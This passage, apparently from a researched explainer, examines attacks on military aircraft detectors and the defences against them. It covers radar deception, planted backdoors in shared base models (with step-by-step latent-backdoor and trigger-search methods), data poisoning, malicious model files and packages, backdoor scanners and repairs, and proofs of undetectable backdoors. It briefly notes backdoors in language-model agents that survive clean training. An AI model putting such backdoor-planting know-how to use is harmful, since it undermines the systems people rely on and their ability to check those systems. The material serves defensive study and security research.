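A printed pattern changes an object's colours, which radar doesn't record. Deceiving radar requires changing how the object reflects radio waves or transmitting false signals. Zhang and colleagues at RAND simulated the first approach by adding strong reflectors to military vehicles in radar scenes. A detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 57 to 32 when the reflectors were on the vehicles, but didn't change when the reflectors were scattered at random. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its mAP back up to 56.

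That test was entirely digital. RAND expects that enough reflectors could hide a vehicle completely. The reflectors would also show up as bright spots and invite a closer look. False transmissions might work too, but they exploit the radar itself and could also fool a human analyst, so replacing the detector wouldn't help.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose a camera misses a disguised aircraft 80% of the time, a radar misses it 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. If either detection raises an alert, the system misses 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of such aircraft, but it also passes on every false alarm from either sensor. If an alert requires both detections, the system misses 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 84%, which is worse than the camera alone.

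Sensors can also fail together. The RAND report cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and a laser scanner, but its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, each time discarding the record of the pedestrian's earlier movement. RAND therefore doubts that a simple majority vote between sensors is enough and recommends keeping a continuous record of each object.

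### Tyres on Russian bombers

The best-known attempt to disguise real aircraft from software uses tyres rather than a computed pattern. A satellite image from August 2023 in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage.

The official explanation for the tyres comes from the United States. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that with tyres on the wings, many computer vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane", as The Defense Post reported. Her statement is informed, but she was speaking about computer vision in general and gave no success rate and named no weapon. The Russian military blogger Fighterbomber posted a picture of a tyre-covered Su-34 without explaining what the tyres were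 for, according to The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*.

Commentators had been guessing since 2023 about what the tyres on Russian aircraft were for and whether they worked. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that they might break up the aircraft's heat signature and confuse cruise missiles that compare the scene with stored images, but called their effectiveness unknown. Business Insider noted that others thought the tyres might be physical shields. After Ukraine's drone raid on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* still considered it unknown whether they worked. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* (2024), the airpower analyst Justin Bronk said that jets painted on the ground were probably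 meant to draw away attack drones with simple cameras.

If the tyres do confuse a neural network, the cause is probably domain shift, because the network was trained on images of bare wings. That would affect a detector trained from scratch as much as one built on a public base model. The tyres also fit RAND's argument about cheaper methods, since laying them out takes no knowledge of the enemy's software. Xataka On's *Russia Has Been Camouflaging Some of Its Fighters and Bombers With Tires* points out that developers could retrain their models on pictures of tyre-covered aircraft, but that Russia could then cover the aircraft with something else.

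## Faults planted in shared models, datasets and code

An attacker who tampers with a base model before the developer downloads it can choose in advance what will deceive the finished detector. The trigger can be as simple as a yellow square, whereas a pattern computed to fool an untampered model may fail when photographed from the air. Such backdoors have survived fine-tuning in several experiments, including one on overhead images, though it tested the classification of whole scenes rather than aircraft detection. Attackers can also tamper with training images, labels and software, and one tampered item can affect every system that reuses it.

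### How a model learns a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, the attacker copies some training images, adds the trigger to the copies and labels them as a class of the attacker's choice. During ordinary training, the network develops features that respond to the trigger because it predicts the new label perfectly. The backdoor works like an accidental shortcut, except that the attacker has chosen the cue. Accuracy on normal test images stays high because none of them contain the trigger.

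*BadNets* (2017), a study from New York University, planted backdoors in a Faster R-CNN detector trained on 8,612 images of US traffic signs. One trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The tampered detector classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the tampered detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used a single photograph taken from the ground, so it doesn't show that a small mark would work from a drone's altitude.

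The researchers also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded only when the trigger was present, where each neuron computes one feature. Such neurons can survive fine-tuning for the same reason inherited shortcuts can. Clean images never contain the cue, so training on them doesn't adjust the weights that respond to it. If the layer is frozen, the neuron's weights don't change. In an unfrozen layer, a neuron that outputs zero for every training image usually gets no correction from the loss, although changes in earlier layers can still alter how it responds.

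### From US to Swedish traffic signs

*BadNets* then tested whether a backdoor survives transfer learning. The researchers acted as a developer who downloads the tampered US model and adapts it to five categories of Swedish sign. They kept the convolutional layers and retrained the three later layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with an untampered US model for comparison.

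| US model used as the base | Ordinary Swedish signs | Swedish signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Tampered | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Tampered, trigger neurons strengthened 10 times | 71.3 | 49.7 |
| Tampered, strengthened 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Tampered, strengthened 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The trigger lowered the clean model's score by 2.5 points and the tampered model's by 13.3, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points of the drop. A developer who tested only ordinary signs would have preferred the tampered model because it scored higher on them.

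The backdoor survived but was much weaker than in the US model, probably because the retrained layers start with random weights on the trigger features and clean images never adjust those weights. Suppose the trigger feature has a value of 5, and its random weights are 0.2 for "transport" and −0.1 for "bomber". The trigger then raises the transport score by 1.0 and lowers the bomber score by 0.5, a shift of 1.5 points. The model still classifies a bomber correctly if the bomber score led by 2 points, but labels it a transport if the lead was only 1 point. If the attacker makes the feature ten times as strong, the shift grows to 15 points, and the model labels nearly every bomber a transport.

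The researchers strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger neurons. The average drop of 25% reported in the short workshop version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, refers to strengthened models. Too much strengthening also reduces accuracy on ordinary images, which could make a developer suspicious.

An attacker could use this kind of backdoor to make an aircraft detector less accurate, but couldn't choose which mistakes it makes. The vehicle model has no "airliner" class, so the attacker has no label to connect the trigger to.

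### Backdoors that wait for a new class

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, solved this problem for the attacker by connecting the trigger to features instead of a label. They call the result a latent backdoor. Applied to aircraft, the attack would work as follows:

1. The attacker retrains a public vehicle model with "airliner" as an extra class, using a few pictures of airliners and many pictures of other objects.
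2. They choose a layer that developers normally freeze, and design a trigger that makes any image produce features similar to an airliner's at that layer.
3. They adjust the model's weights to bring the features even closer, while keeping ordinary images accurate.
4. They replace the classification layer, so that "airliner" disappears from the list of classes, and publish the model.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble the feature-matching attack on public base models, except that the attacker can change the model's weights as well as the picture.

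The published model has no "airliner" class, so tests can't make it output that label. The backdoor becomes active when a developer adds the class and trains a new head to associate it with an airliner's features. The new model then classifies a bomber carrying the trigger as an airliner.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four classifiers. The trigger was a square in the bottom right corner that covered 4% of the image. The table shows percentages, and "several images" means 3 to 50 pictures of the target class.

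| Task | Layers frozen | Success with several images | Success with one image | Accuracy, tampered base | Accuracy, clean base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 of 4 | 96.6 | 46.6 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| Traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 100 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
| Faces | 14 of 16 | 100 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 97.4 |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 100 | 78.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 |

The accuracy figures come from the several-image attack. The face model lost 5.6 points, but a developer would notice the drop only by comparing the model with a clean version.

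In another test, Yao and colleagues used their own smartphone photographs of US stop signs as the target pictures, and the attack succeeded every time. An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once, in case one of the target classes becomes useful later. With nine politicians as targets, the success rate was still 60%. An enemy could similarly target an aircraft type that hasn't yet entered service, if it had pictures of the aircraft.

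The trigger's fixed position makes it less practical against aircraft detectors, because nobody on the ground can control what appears in the corner of a satellite tile. A practical trigger would have to sit on or beside the aircraft and work at different positions and scales, as the yellow square did on traffic signs of different sizes.

The attack also depends heavily on layers staying frozen. Yao and colleagues planted a backdoor at layer 14 of the face model, and its success rate fell to zero when they retrained any earlier layer.

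### Hiding the backdoor in stable parts of the network

An attacker can help a backdoor survive fine-tuning by putting it in parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes. In *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) ranked neurons, chose ones that a developer was unlikely to remove or change much, and altered only some of the weights connected to those neurons. They didn't need the original training images because they generated substitutes from the model itself.

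In a face recognition network, Wang and colleagues' backdoor worked on 95.4% of images even after pruning, which removes neurons that contribute little. Without the retraining step designed to withstand pruning, the backdoor worked on 31.5%. The attack also succeeded on brain scans and heart recordings. But the researchers assumed that the developer would freeze the copied layers and that the attacker knew which ones, so these results don't show that the backdoor survives full fine-tuning.

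More recent attacks on other kinds of model do not rely on that assumption. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) measured which parts of robot-control models change least during fine-tuning and planted backdoors only there. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack succeeded in 95.3% and 91.7% of cases on two sets of simulated tasks and in 79.8% on real robots. An earlier method had success rates between 32% and 39%. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in language-model agents still worked more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples. Neither study involved aircraft images, but both are evidence that training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors.

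How well a backdoor survives also depends on the network's design. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports fine-tuning the last layers of tampered German traffic-sign classifiers on about 390 clean images. After 20 passes through the images, the backdoor's success rate fell from 75.0% to 4.9% in a small convolutional network, but only from 70.8% to 56.2% in a vision transformer. This fine-tuning was an attempt to clean the models and did not transfer them to a new task.

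Accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to whether cleaning had removed the backdoor. In a test on small photographs, one pass of fine-tuning raised a tampered network's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the 80.2% of a clean network, but the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

### Overhead scenes and current base models

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence closest to aircraft detection. They planted backdoors in three widely used base models, then fine-tuned every layer on clean overhead images, a procedure that had defeated latent backdoors.

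Their attack has three stages. The attacker first collects images similar to those the developer will probably use, and fine-tunes several copies of the base model on them to imitate the developer's work. They then search for a trigger that has little effect on the original model but a strong effect on the copies. The search minimises

−ln(1 − p₀) + 2 × average of −ln(pₖ)

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gives the target class when the trigger is present, and each pₖ is the same probability for one of the copies. If p₀ is 0.01 and every pₖ is 0.9, the loss is about 0.22. A trigger that has no effect anywhere, with all the probabilities at 0.01, has a loss of about 9.2. Using several copies matters because a trigger designed on only one may fail on the developer's version. The benefit mostly levelled off at five.

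In the second stage, the attacker trains the base model on the expected task and the backdoor together. Jin and colleagues argue that both then depend on the same features, so fine-tuning can't easily erase the backdoor while improving performance on the task. Consistent with this, models that had learned the task better before release tended to keep a stronger backdoor. In the third stage, the attacker trains the model to ignore the trigger until someone fine-tunes it.

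For the overhead test, the attacker used images from RESISC45, and the developer fine-tuned and tested on UC Merced, a different collection of aerial scenes. The target class was "parking lot", which appears in both datasets. The table shows the percentage of images from other classes that the model labelled "parking lot" only after the trigger was added.

| Base model | Accuracy on ordinary images | New attack | Best earlier targeted attack |
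|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 17.9 |
| CLIP | 92.3 | 48.9 | 0.6 |
| DINOv2 | 91.3 | 39.7 | 5.3 |

These are averages over five runs, and the CLIP result is uncertain by about 17 points either way. DINOv2 was the hardest of the three to deceive, as in the tests with adversarial examples, but a 40% success rate against it is still useful to an attacker. The attack also worked after LoRA fine-tuning, succeeding 55% of the time in a single run on house-number images.

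The main limitation is that the attacker must predict the developer's task and have images similar to the developer's. Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor using photographs of house numbers. It worked on 45.2% of images after fine-tuning on more house numbers, but on 0.04% after fine-tuning on handwritten digits, even though the classes were the same ten digits.

An attacker could probably predict an air force's classes quite easily, because the names of military aircraft are public and datasets such as MAR20 contain pictures of many types. The sensor is harder to predict, and a backdoor made with clear satellite images might disappear after fine-tuning on radar, as happened with handwritten digits.

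Attacking a detector presents another difficulty. The attack on scenes had to change only one label per image, but hiding a bomber from a detector requires changing the label on its box or removing the box. *BadNets* changed labels in a detector, but that was before the strict test of retraining every layer on a new task.

### Wrong labels and altered training images

An attacker can also tamper with the training data and let the developer build the faulty model. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a data collector who labels a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet". A model trained on that picture will be more likely to mistake that fighter for a passenger jet.

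A few wrong labels usually do little harm when there are many correct ones. Suppose a share q of the images of one fighter type carry the label "passenger jet". If the network treats all these images alike and gives them a probability p of being passenger jets, its average loss is

−q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q. With 10% wrong labels, the network learns to give "passenger jet" a probability of about 10% and still classifies the aircraft as a fighter. The attacker needs more than half the labels to change the usual answer. That would take 196 wrong labels for a type with 390 training images, but only 13 for a type with 24. Rare aircraft types are therefore easier to corrupt, although a real network can also memorise individual images, including wrongly labelled ones.

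Wrong labels probably matter more in the aircraft images than in the base model's training data. A developer normally replaces the base model's head, which contains much of what the model learned about particular labels. Wrong labels in the base model's data could still make its features less useful, but they wouldn't directly train the new head to classify a fighter as a passenger jet.

Lohn thinks simple label swaps may be too easy to detect, and describes a subtler method called "poison frogs". Researchers made almost invisible changes to pictures of frogs but left all the labels correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. A model trained on the pictures mistook planes for frogs. The changes make a frog picture produce features similar to those of a particular plane, so a model that learns to label those features "frog" may give the plane the same label.

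Attackers may not need access to the dataset. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that a country controls its own aircraft and can change how they look to foreign sensors. For example, it could keep a conspicuous mark on its bombers for years and remove it when a war begins. A detector trained on the earlier images might have learned to rely on the mark, even if the images and labels were genuine and the developer had stored them securely.

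Labelling creates another opportunity for tampering. Comiter notes that preparing military data takes so long that armed forces may use non-experts or outside companies, which makes it harder to control who can see or change the data. Using experts to label images, as RarePlanes did, reduces mistakes, but an expert could still mislabel images deliberately.

### Unsafe model files and software libraries

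Opening a downloaded model can also compromise the computer. Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle, which can contain instructions as well as numbers. Opening a tampered pickle file can run an attacker's program before the model processes any images. That program could steal the aircraft images or alter other models, so it could do more damage than a backdoor in one detector.

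Lohn describes a related flaw in NumPy, a library that most machine learning software uses. Researchers discovered in 2019 that the flaw could let attackers run any code, and it received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. TensorFlow, one of the main libraries for building neural networks, had two listed security flaws for 2019 and 34 for 2020. Some of that increase may be because more people were looking for them.

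Other attackers have put malicious code directly into software packages:

- In 2016, a student uploaded packages with names similar to popular ones and waited for people to mistype them. The code reached 23 US government accounts and two US military accounts.
- In 2018, an attacker stole the password of the author of SSH Decorator, a tool for secure connections, and changed the tool so that it sent out users' secret keys.
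- In December 2024, attackers slipped a cryptocurrency miner into official releases of Ultralytics, a package that many developers use to train YOLO detectors.

The Ultralytics case is the most relevant because YOLO is a common choice for detecting aircraft and vehicles. The attackers wanted computing power, but a spy could have used the same access. None of these incidents involved a backdoor in a model's weights. Researchers planted all the backdoors described above in their own experiments, and Lohn acknowledges that it is difficult to know exactly how serious the risk is.

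A developer can check whether a file has changed by computing its hash, a short digital fingerprint, and comparing it with the one the publisher lists. *BadNets* found that people often neglected this check. The Caffe Model Zoo, a popular site for sharing models, linked to 22 pages that listed no hash. Another model's hash didn't match its file, but none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. Lohn adds that many libraries either skipped the check or used MD5, an outdated hash that lets an attacker create a good file and a malicious one with the same fingerprint. Even a secure hash shows only that the file is the one its publisher intended to share, not that the publisher was honest.

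Libraries can also introduce faults when they prepare images. Lohn gives the example of a picture that shows a university campus at full size and a triceratops after the software shrinks it to 299 by 299 pixels. The attack works when the software keeps only some of the original pixels. If it reduces a picture 2,990 pixels wide by keeping every tenth pixel in each direction, an attacker has to replace only 1% of the pixels to control the small version completely. A person labelling the full-size picture could then approve an image different from the one the model trains on. Software that averages neighbouring pixels largely prevents this, and developers can easily detect the attack if they look for it.

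### One shared source, many systems

Comiter argues that military organisations are especially likely to share datasets and models because they are so expensive to create. The US Department of Defense had already said that shared data and reusable tools would be part of the foundation of its AI work. Comiter argues that this sharing creates a "single point of vulnerability". An enemy who corrupts one dataset could affect every model trained on it, and an enemy who steals it could use it to design adversarial examples against all those models. He therefore recommends that critical systems not share data by default.

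Lohn likewise compares public resources to a well that everyone drinks from, and gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption tool OpenSSL. A handful of volunteers maintained the tool, but at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable when the flaw became public in 2014. A popular base model could spread a fault in a similar way, although a backdoor made for one task may not survive fine-tuning for a very different one.

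The main reply is that one shared resource can be checked far more carefully than many separate ones. Comiter concedes that a specialised provider may be better able to invest in security. Lohn proposes a trusted repository of data, models and libraries, with a score for how confident the checkers are in each. Many organisations are poorly placed to do this checking alone. *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (Herpig, 2020) cites a survey in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems.

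Suppose ten military units can either build their own detectors, each with a 10% chance of containing a planted fault, or share one carefully checked model that has a 2% chance of containing one.

| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty detectors | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one faulty detector | 65% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten are faulty | one in ten billion | 2% |

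Sharing a model reduces the average number of faulty detectors by 80%, but makes it much more likely that all ten fail together. A 2% chance of losing every detector at once may be unacceptable if all the units rely on them to warn of an attack, but the average probably matters more if the units can still identify aircraft by other means. A shared model is also a more valuable target, so enemies may put more effort into corrupting it. Sharing still gives a lower average as long as the shared model's chance of a fault stays below 10%.

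The figures for separate models are too optimistic, however, because they assume that faults occur independently. If ten units each fine-tune their own copy of DINOv2, all ten detectors share the same base model. The units probably also use the same few libraries and public datasets. Refusing to share military data wouldn't remove these shared sources of failure, and it would leave each unit with fewer examples of rare aircraft.

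The case for sharing is strongest for a closed collection that many units can use but only a few people can change. Limiting who can change it makes tampering harder, while sharing it gives every unit enough images of rare aircraft types. This arrangement does less to prevent theft, since an enemy could steal the collection from any unit that holds a copy.

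## Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to check where a base model came from before using it. Defences applied later stop attacks that this check misses, but they usually reduce accuracy somewhat or require much more training. Scanners can find many planted backdoors, including in object detectors, though a 2022 proof shows that some backdoors would escape any practical test.

### Checking the base model before use

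A simple way to spread a backdoor is to download a popular model, tamper with it and upload it again under a similar name. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which describes a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, treats this as a realistic threat. Signed files are a good defence. The publisher uses a secret key to turn the file's hash into a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this publisher signed this exact file. A hash alone on a download page offers less protection, because an impostor can list the hash of the tampered file.

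Checking a signature takes seconds and doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. Like a hash, it doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher, or against an insider who altered the model before signing it. The developer should also compare the network's layers with the published design, because an attacker can hide a backdoor in the design itself, for instance in an unusual pooling layer. Reese and colleagues consider this fairly easy to spot, since any departure from a well-known design needs a justification.

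A record of origin lists the training images, code, settings and everyone who changed the model. It should also explain where the random starting weights came from. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that a trainer can plant a backdoor in certain simple networks by tampering only with the random numbers, while using the correct data and algorithm. One remedy they discuss is for the customer to supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that training ran correctly. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. This remedy also suits only customers who are hiring computing power, because a customer who relies on the supplier's expertise has no agreed procedure to check.

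Records can be false, so Chen and colleagues suggest using their fingerprinting method as a forensic check. An air force could use it to test whether a contractor's "in-house" model was built from a public one with a known backdoor. Creating each test image takes 30,000 optimisation steps, but the same images work on every model built on that base. The method sometimes reports false matches, so a match is a reason to question the contractor but shouldn't count as proof.

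### Starting from a model trained to resist attack

Some base models have had adversarial training, in which the algorithm alters each training image to make the loss as large as possible and then adjusts the weights to lower it again:

minimise over w: the average of max L(w, x + δ), with δ no larger than ε

Here w stands for the weights, x for an image, δ for the change to it and ε for the largest change allowed. Finding a harmful δ takes several gradient calculations. With seven steps per image, training needs about eight calculations instead of one. Whoever trains the base model pays for this computing, but the training often makes the developer's model less accurate on ordinary images.

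It is uncertain how much adversarial training of a public model protects a detector fine-tuned from it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, point out that this training isn't tailored to the fine-tuned model. Further training on ordinary aircraft images may also gradually remove the resistance to attack. Freezing the layers would preserve that resistance, but would also give the detector exactly the same features as the public model. In text classification, Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, found that adversarial training did not stop their attacks, which exploited misleading cues such as an article's length.

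Adversarial training also has a side effect. Reese and colleagues found that backdoor scanners sometimes raised false alarms on clean models that had been adversarially trained.

### Moving the features away from the public model

Since ordinary retraining often leaves a fine-tuned model's features close to those of its public base, Wang and colleagues, who devised the feature-matching attack, proposed forcing a larger change by adding a condition to the training:

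minimise L subject to ‖F(x) − T(x)‖ > D

The condition requires F(x), the fine-tuned model's features for an image, to be at least a distance D from T(x), the base model's features for the same image. It conflicts with Li and colleagues' penalty for forgetting, which keeps the weights near their old values, so a developer would find it hard to use both. According to Rezaei and Liu, the condition also lengthens training and requires the base model's original images and labels, which the publisher may not have released.

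Raising the learning rate is a cruder way to change the features. Pal and Tople tried this on a fake-news detector built on BERT, a public language model. With a learning rate of 0.000001 for the copied layers, the detector was 92% accurate. A rate of 0.001 changed the features enough to hinder one of their attacks, but accuracy fell to 70%. If real and fake articles were equally common, the detector lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

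The downside was smaller when Wu and colleagues compared several defences on image classifiers of 83 faces and 43 traffic signs. Each table cell gives the percentage for faces, then for signs.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attacks that got the chosen label | Attacks that got any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 / 96.5 | 92.5 / 43.5 | 99.8 / 95.2 |
| Randomly deleting parts of the input | 49.0 / 90.5 | 4.8 / 2.3 | 90.8 / 40.9 |
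| Forcing features away from the base | 95.1 / 94.0 | 20.6 / 8.4 | 79.0 / 62.7 |
| Pruned checking models | 91.6 / 92.9 | 6.1 / 5.6 | 8.5 / 8.1 |

Forcing the features apart reduced accuracy by three points or less. It worked fairly well against attackers who needed a particular label, but much less well against those who would accept any wrong label. Randomly deleting parts of the input blocked nearly all chosen-label attacks, but halved the face classifier's accuracy.

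### Pruning and combining several models

The last row of the table shows Wu and colleagues' own defence, a set of checking models that each tell only two classes apart. For every pair of classes, the developer copies the base model, removes the connections that respond least to images of those two classes, and retrains the unfrozen layers. Each checker loses different connections, so the checkers differ from the public model and from each other, and one altered image is unlikely to fool them all.

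In use, the fine-tuned model classifies the image first. If the result is "airliner", the system randomly picks five checkers that each compare airliners with one other aircraft type, and rejects the image if any of them classifies it as the other type. With 20 aircraft types there would be 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 checkers, including 19 for airliners. Only one of those 19 compares airliners with bombers, but Wu and colleagues found that many of the others also reject an altered image.

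The defence lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on faces and 3.6 on signs, partly because any of the five checkers can reject a clean image. On an airfield with 30 aircraft, a 6.5-point loss would give an analyst about two more aircraft to examine. Each classification took about 2.1 seconds on a single processor core, up from 0.5. Wu and colleagues report only 3% more memory, but that figure appears to include the pruning marks for just one checker, so storing the marks for all 190 would take much more.

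The defence also relies on secrecy. In tests on faces, an attacker who knew how it worked got the chosen label 26.2% of the time and some wrong label 80.1% of the time. When the same attacker didn't know how heavily the developer had pruned each layer, those rates fell to 10.1% and 40.0%. An aircraft detector has a further gap because the checkers can examine only the boxes the detector draws, so they have nothing to check if an attack makes it draw none.

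### Scanning for backdoors

TrojAI, which began in 2020, was the largest public test of whether software can find backdoors in finished models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran it as a series of competitions with results on a public leaderboard. In each round, a test team trained clean and backdoored models and kept many of them hidden on NIST's computers. Research teams then submitted scanners that rated how suspicious each hidden model was. The main score became the AUC, which is the chance that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

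The teams settled on two methods. One is weight analysis, which computes statistics from a model's weights, such as the largest value in each layer, and compares them with those of models known to be clean or tampered with. It is fast, but it needs reference models and becomes less reliable as networks grow.

For a pair of classes, trigger inversion uses gradient descent to search for a small patch that changes the model's prediction from one class to the other on many images. An unusually effective patch suggests that someone planted it. The best AUC with this method was between 0.91 and 0.93 in each of the first four image classification rounds and 0.86 in a later one. In two object detection rounds it was 0.96 and 0.93.

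The object-detection rounds are closest to this case. Several existing scanners took about 50 hours per model to check every combination of classes and boxes, when the rules allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, took a few hundred seconds per model. It picks out a few suspicious pairs of classes, then tries patches near objects in clean images and concentrates on the boxes that respond most. On 594 detectors, ODSCAN was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for older scanners adapted to the task.

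About half of those detectors had backdoors, probably a far higher share than among public models. Suppose 10 of 1,000 public models have a backdoor, and a scanner misclassifies about 6% of both clean and backdoored models. It would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 59 clean models, so only about one in seven flagged models would have a backdoor.

Some false alarms still reveal a real weakness. Clean models learn shortcuts that nobody planted, and a patch that exploits one can succeed more than half the time. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and warn that an attacker could use them like planted triggers.

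Scanners also adapt poorly to new conditions. One team's scanners did well in the third image round but badly on models from the second and fourth. Many scanners were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training, and trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Backdoors that work only some of the time may be harder to find. Four scanners with perfect earlier scores gave very mixed results on 12 language models with such backdoors, and the worst was close to guessing. In another language round, though, the median drop was less than 0.05. Combining scanners from several teams worked better than combining scanners from one team.

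Keeping an unmodified copy of the original model makes scanning much easier, because the developer can look for odd behaviour in whatever changed. This doesn't help if the original publisher planted the backdoor. Developers of aircraft detectors should also scan both before and after fine-tuning, because some backdoors stay dormant until the model is fine-tuned.

### Repairing a tampered model

Throwing away a suspicious model is safe but wasteful, so TrojAI later tested repairs as well. It scored them by fidelity:

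fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack's success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracies on ordinary images. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 19% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The next table gives results for street-sign classifiers, with all columns except fidelity in per cent.

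| Repair | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24 | 71 | 51 | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20 | 84 | 91 | 0.79 |
| Correcting the model's internal features | 7 | 96 | 98 | 0.97 |

Simple pruning left clean models only 51% accurate, so a developer who pruned a model after a scanner's false alarm could badly reduce its accuracy. Correcting the features worked far better, and Reese and colleagues also report a fidelity of 0.94 for this method. But this method and the rejection method had learned from 288 sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and used 300 clean reference images. An air force would first have to build a similar collection of tampered aircraft-recognition models. The reference images also have to suit the task. In a related test, using images from elsewhere raised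 the attack's success from 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy from 97% to 90%.

Selective amnesia is a repair method that doesn't require knowledge of the trigger. It uses catastrophic forgetting by retraining the model on randomly labelled clean images until it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again with a small set of correct labels. As with the other repairs, nobody can be certain that the backdoor has gone, and Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

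### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no scanner can succeed against every backdoor. In their first construction, the attacker adds a small check to an ordinary classifier, using a digital signature, the same tool that protects downloaded files. The check reads a code from the last bits of some pixel values and tests whether it is a valid signature, made with the attacker's secret key, for the rest of the image. The model changes its answer if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves exactly as before.

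Changing the last bit of a colour value moves it by only 1 on the scale of 0 to 255, so nobody would see the difference. The attacker can sign any image, but a tester without the key can't. If a random guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being valid, a tester who tried a billion images a second for a century would have a chance of about 10⁻²⁰ of setting off the backdoor.

This proof assumes that the tester sees only the model's outputs. A developer with access to the weights might notice the extra check. The proof also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes their existence as the minimal assumption needed.

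The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It works for two simple kinds of network whose features come from random numbers. The attacker replaces those numbers with others that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that mathematicians believe no efficient algorithm can solve, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The problem involves lattices for one kind of network and faint structure in noisy data for the other. A tester with unlimited computing power could still find the backdoor.

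*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* states that the second proof applies only to single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution. A pretrained aircraft detector has many layers, and its weights follow no such simple distribution. The first construction works with any classifier, but it would be hard to use with real aircraft. An enemy can't use paint or tyres to set the last bit of each pixel in someone else's satellite image, and resizing the image would destroy the signature. The threat is more serious if the enemy can alter image files.

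Fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues built a version of the signature backdoor that survives further training by gradient descent. Adding random noise to each image can disable a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. But an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it, and enough noise to be safe could make the model useless on ordinary images. The proof also limits what robustness tests can establish, because a model could look exactly like one that resists all adversarial examples yet have an adversarial version of every image.

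Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more encouraging result for defenders when attackers can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker's training procedure must learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

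Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an air force may not have until after an attack. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. The result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, so it doesn't contradict the proof that some backdoors escape detection.

### Removal without detection

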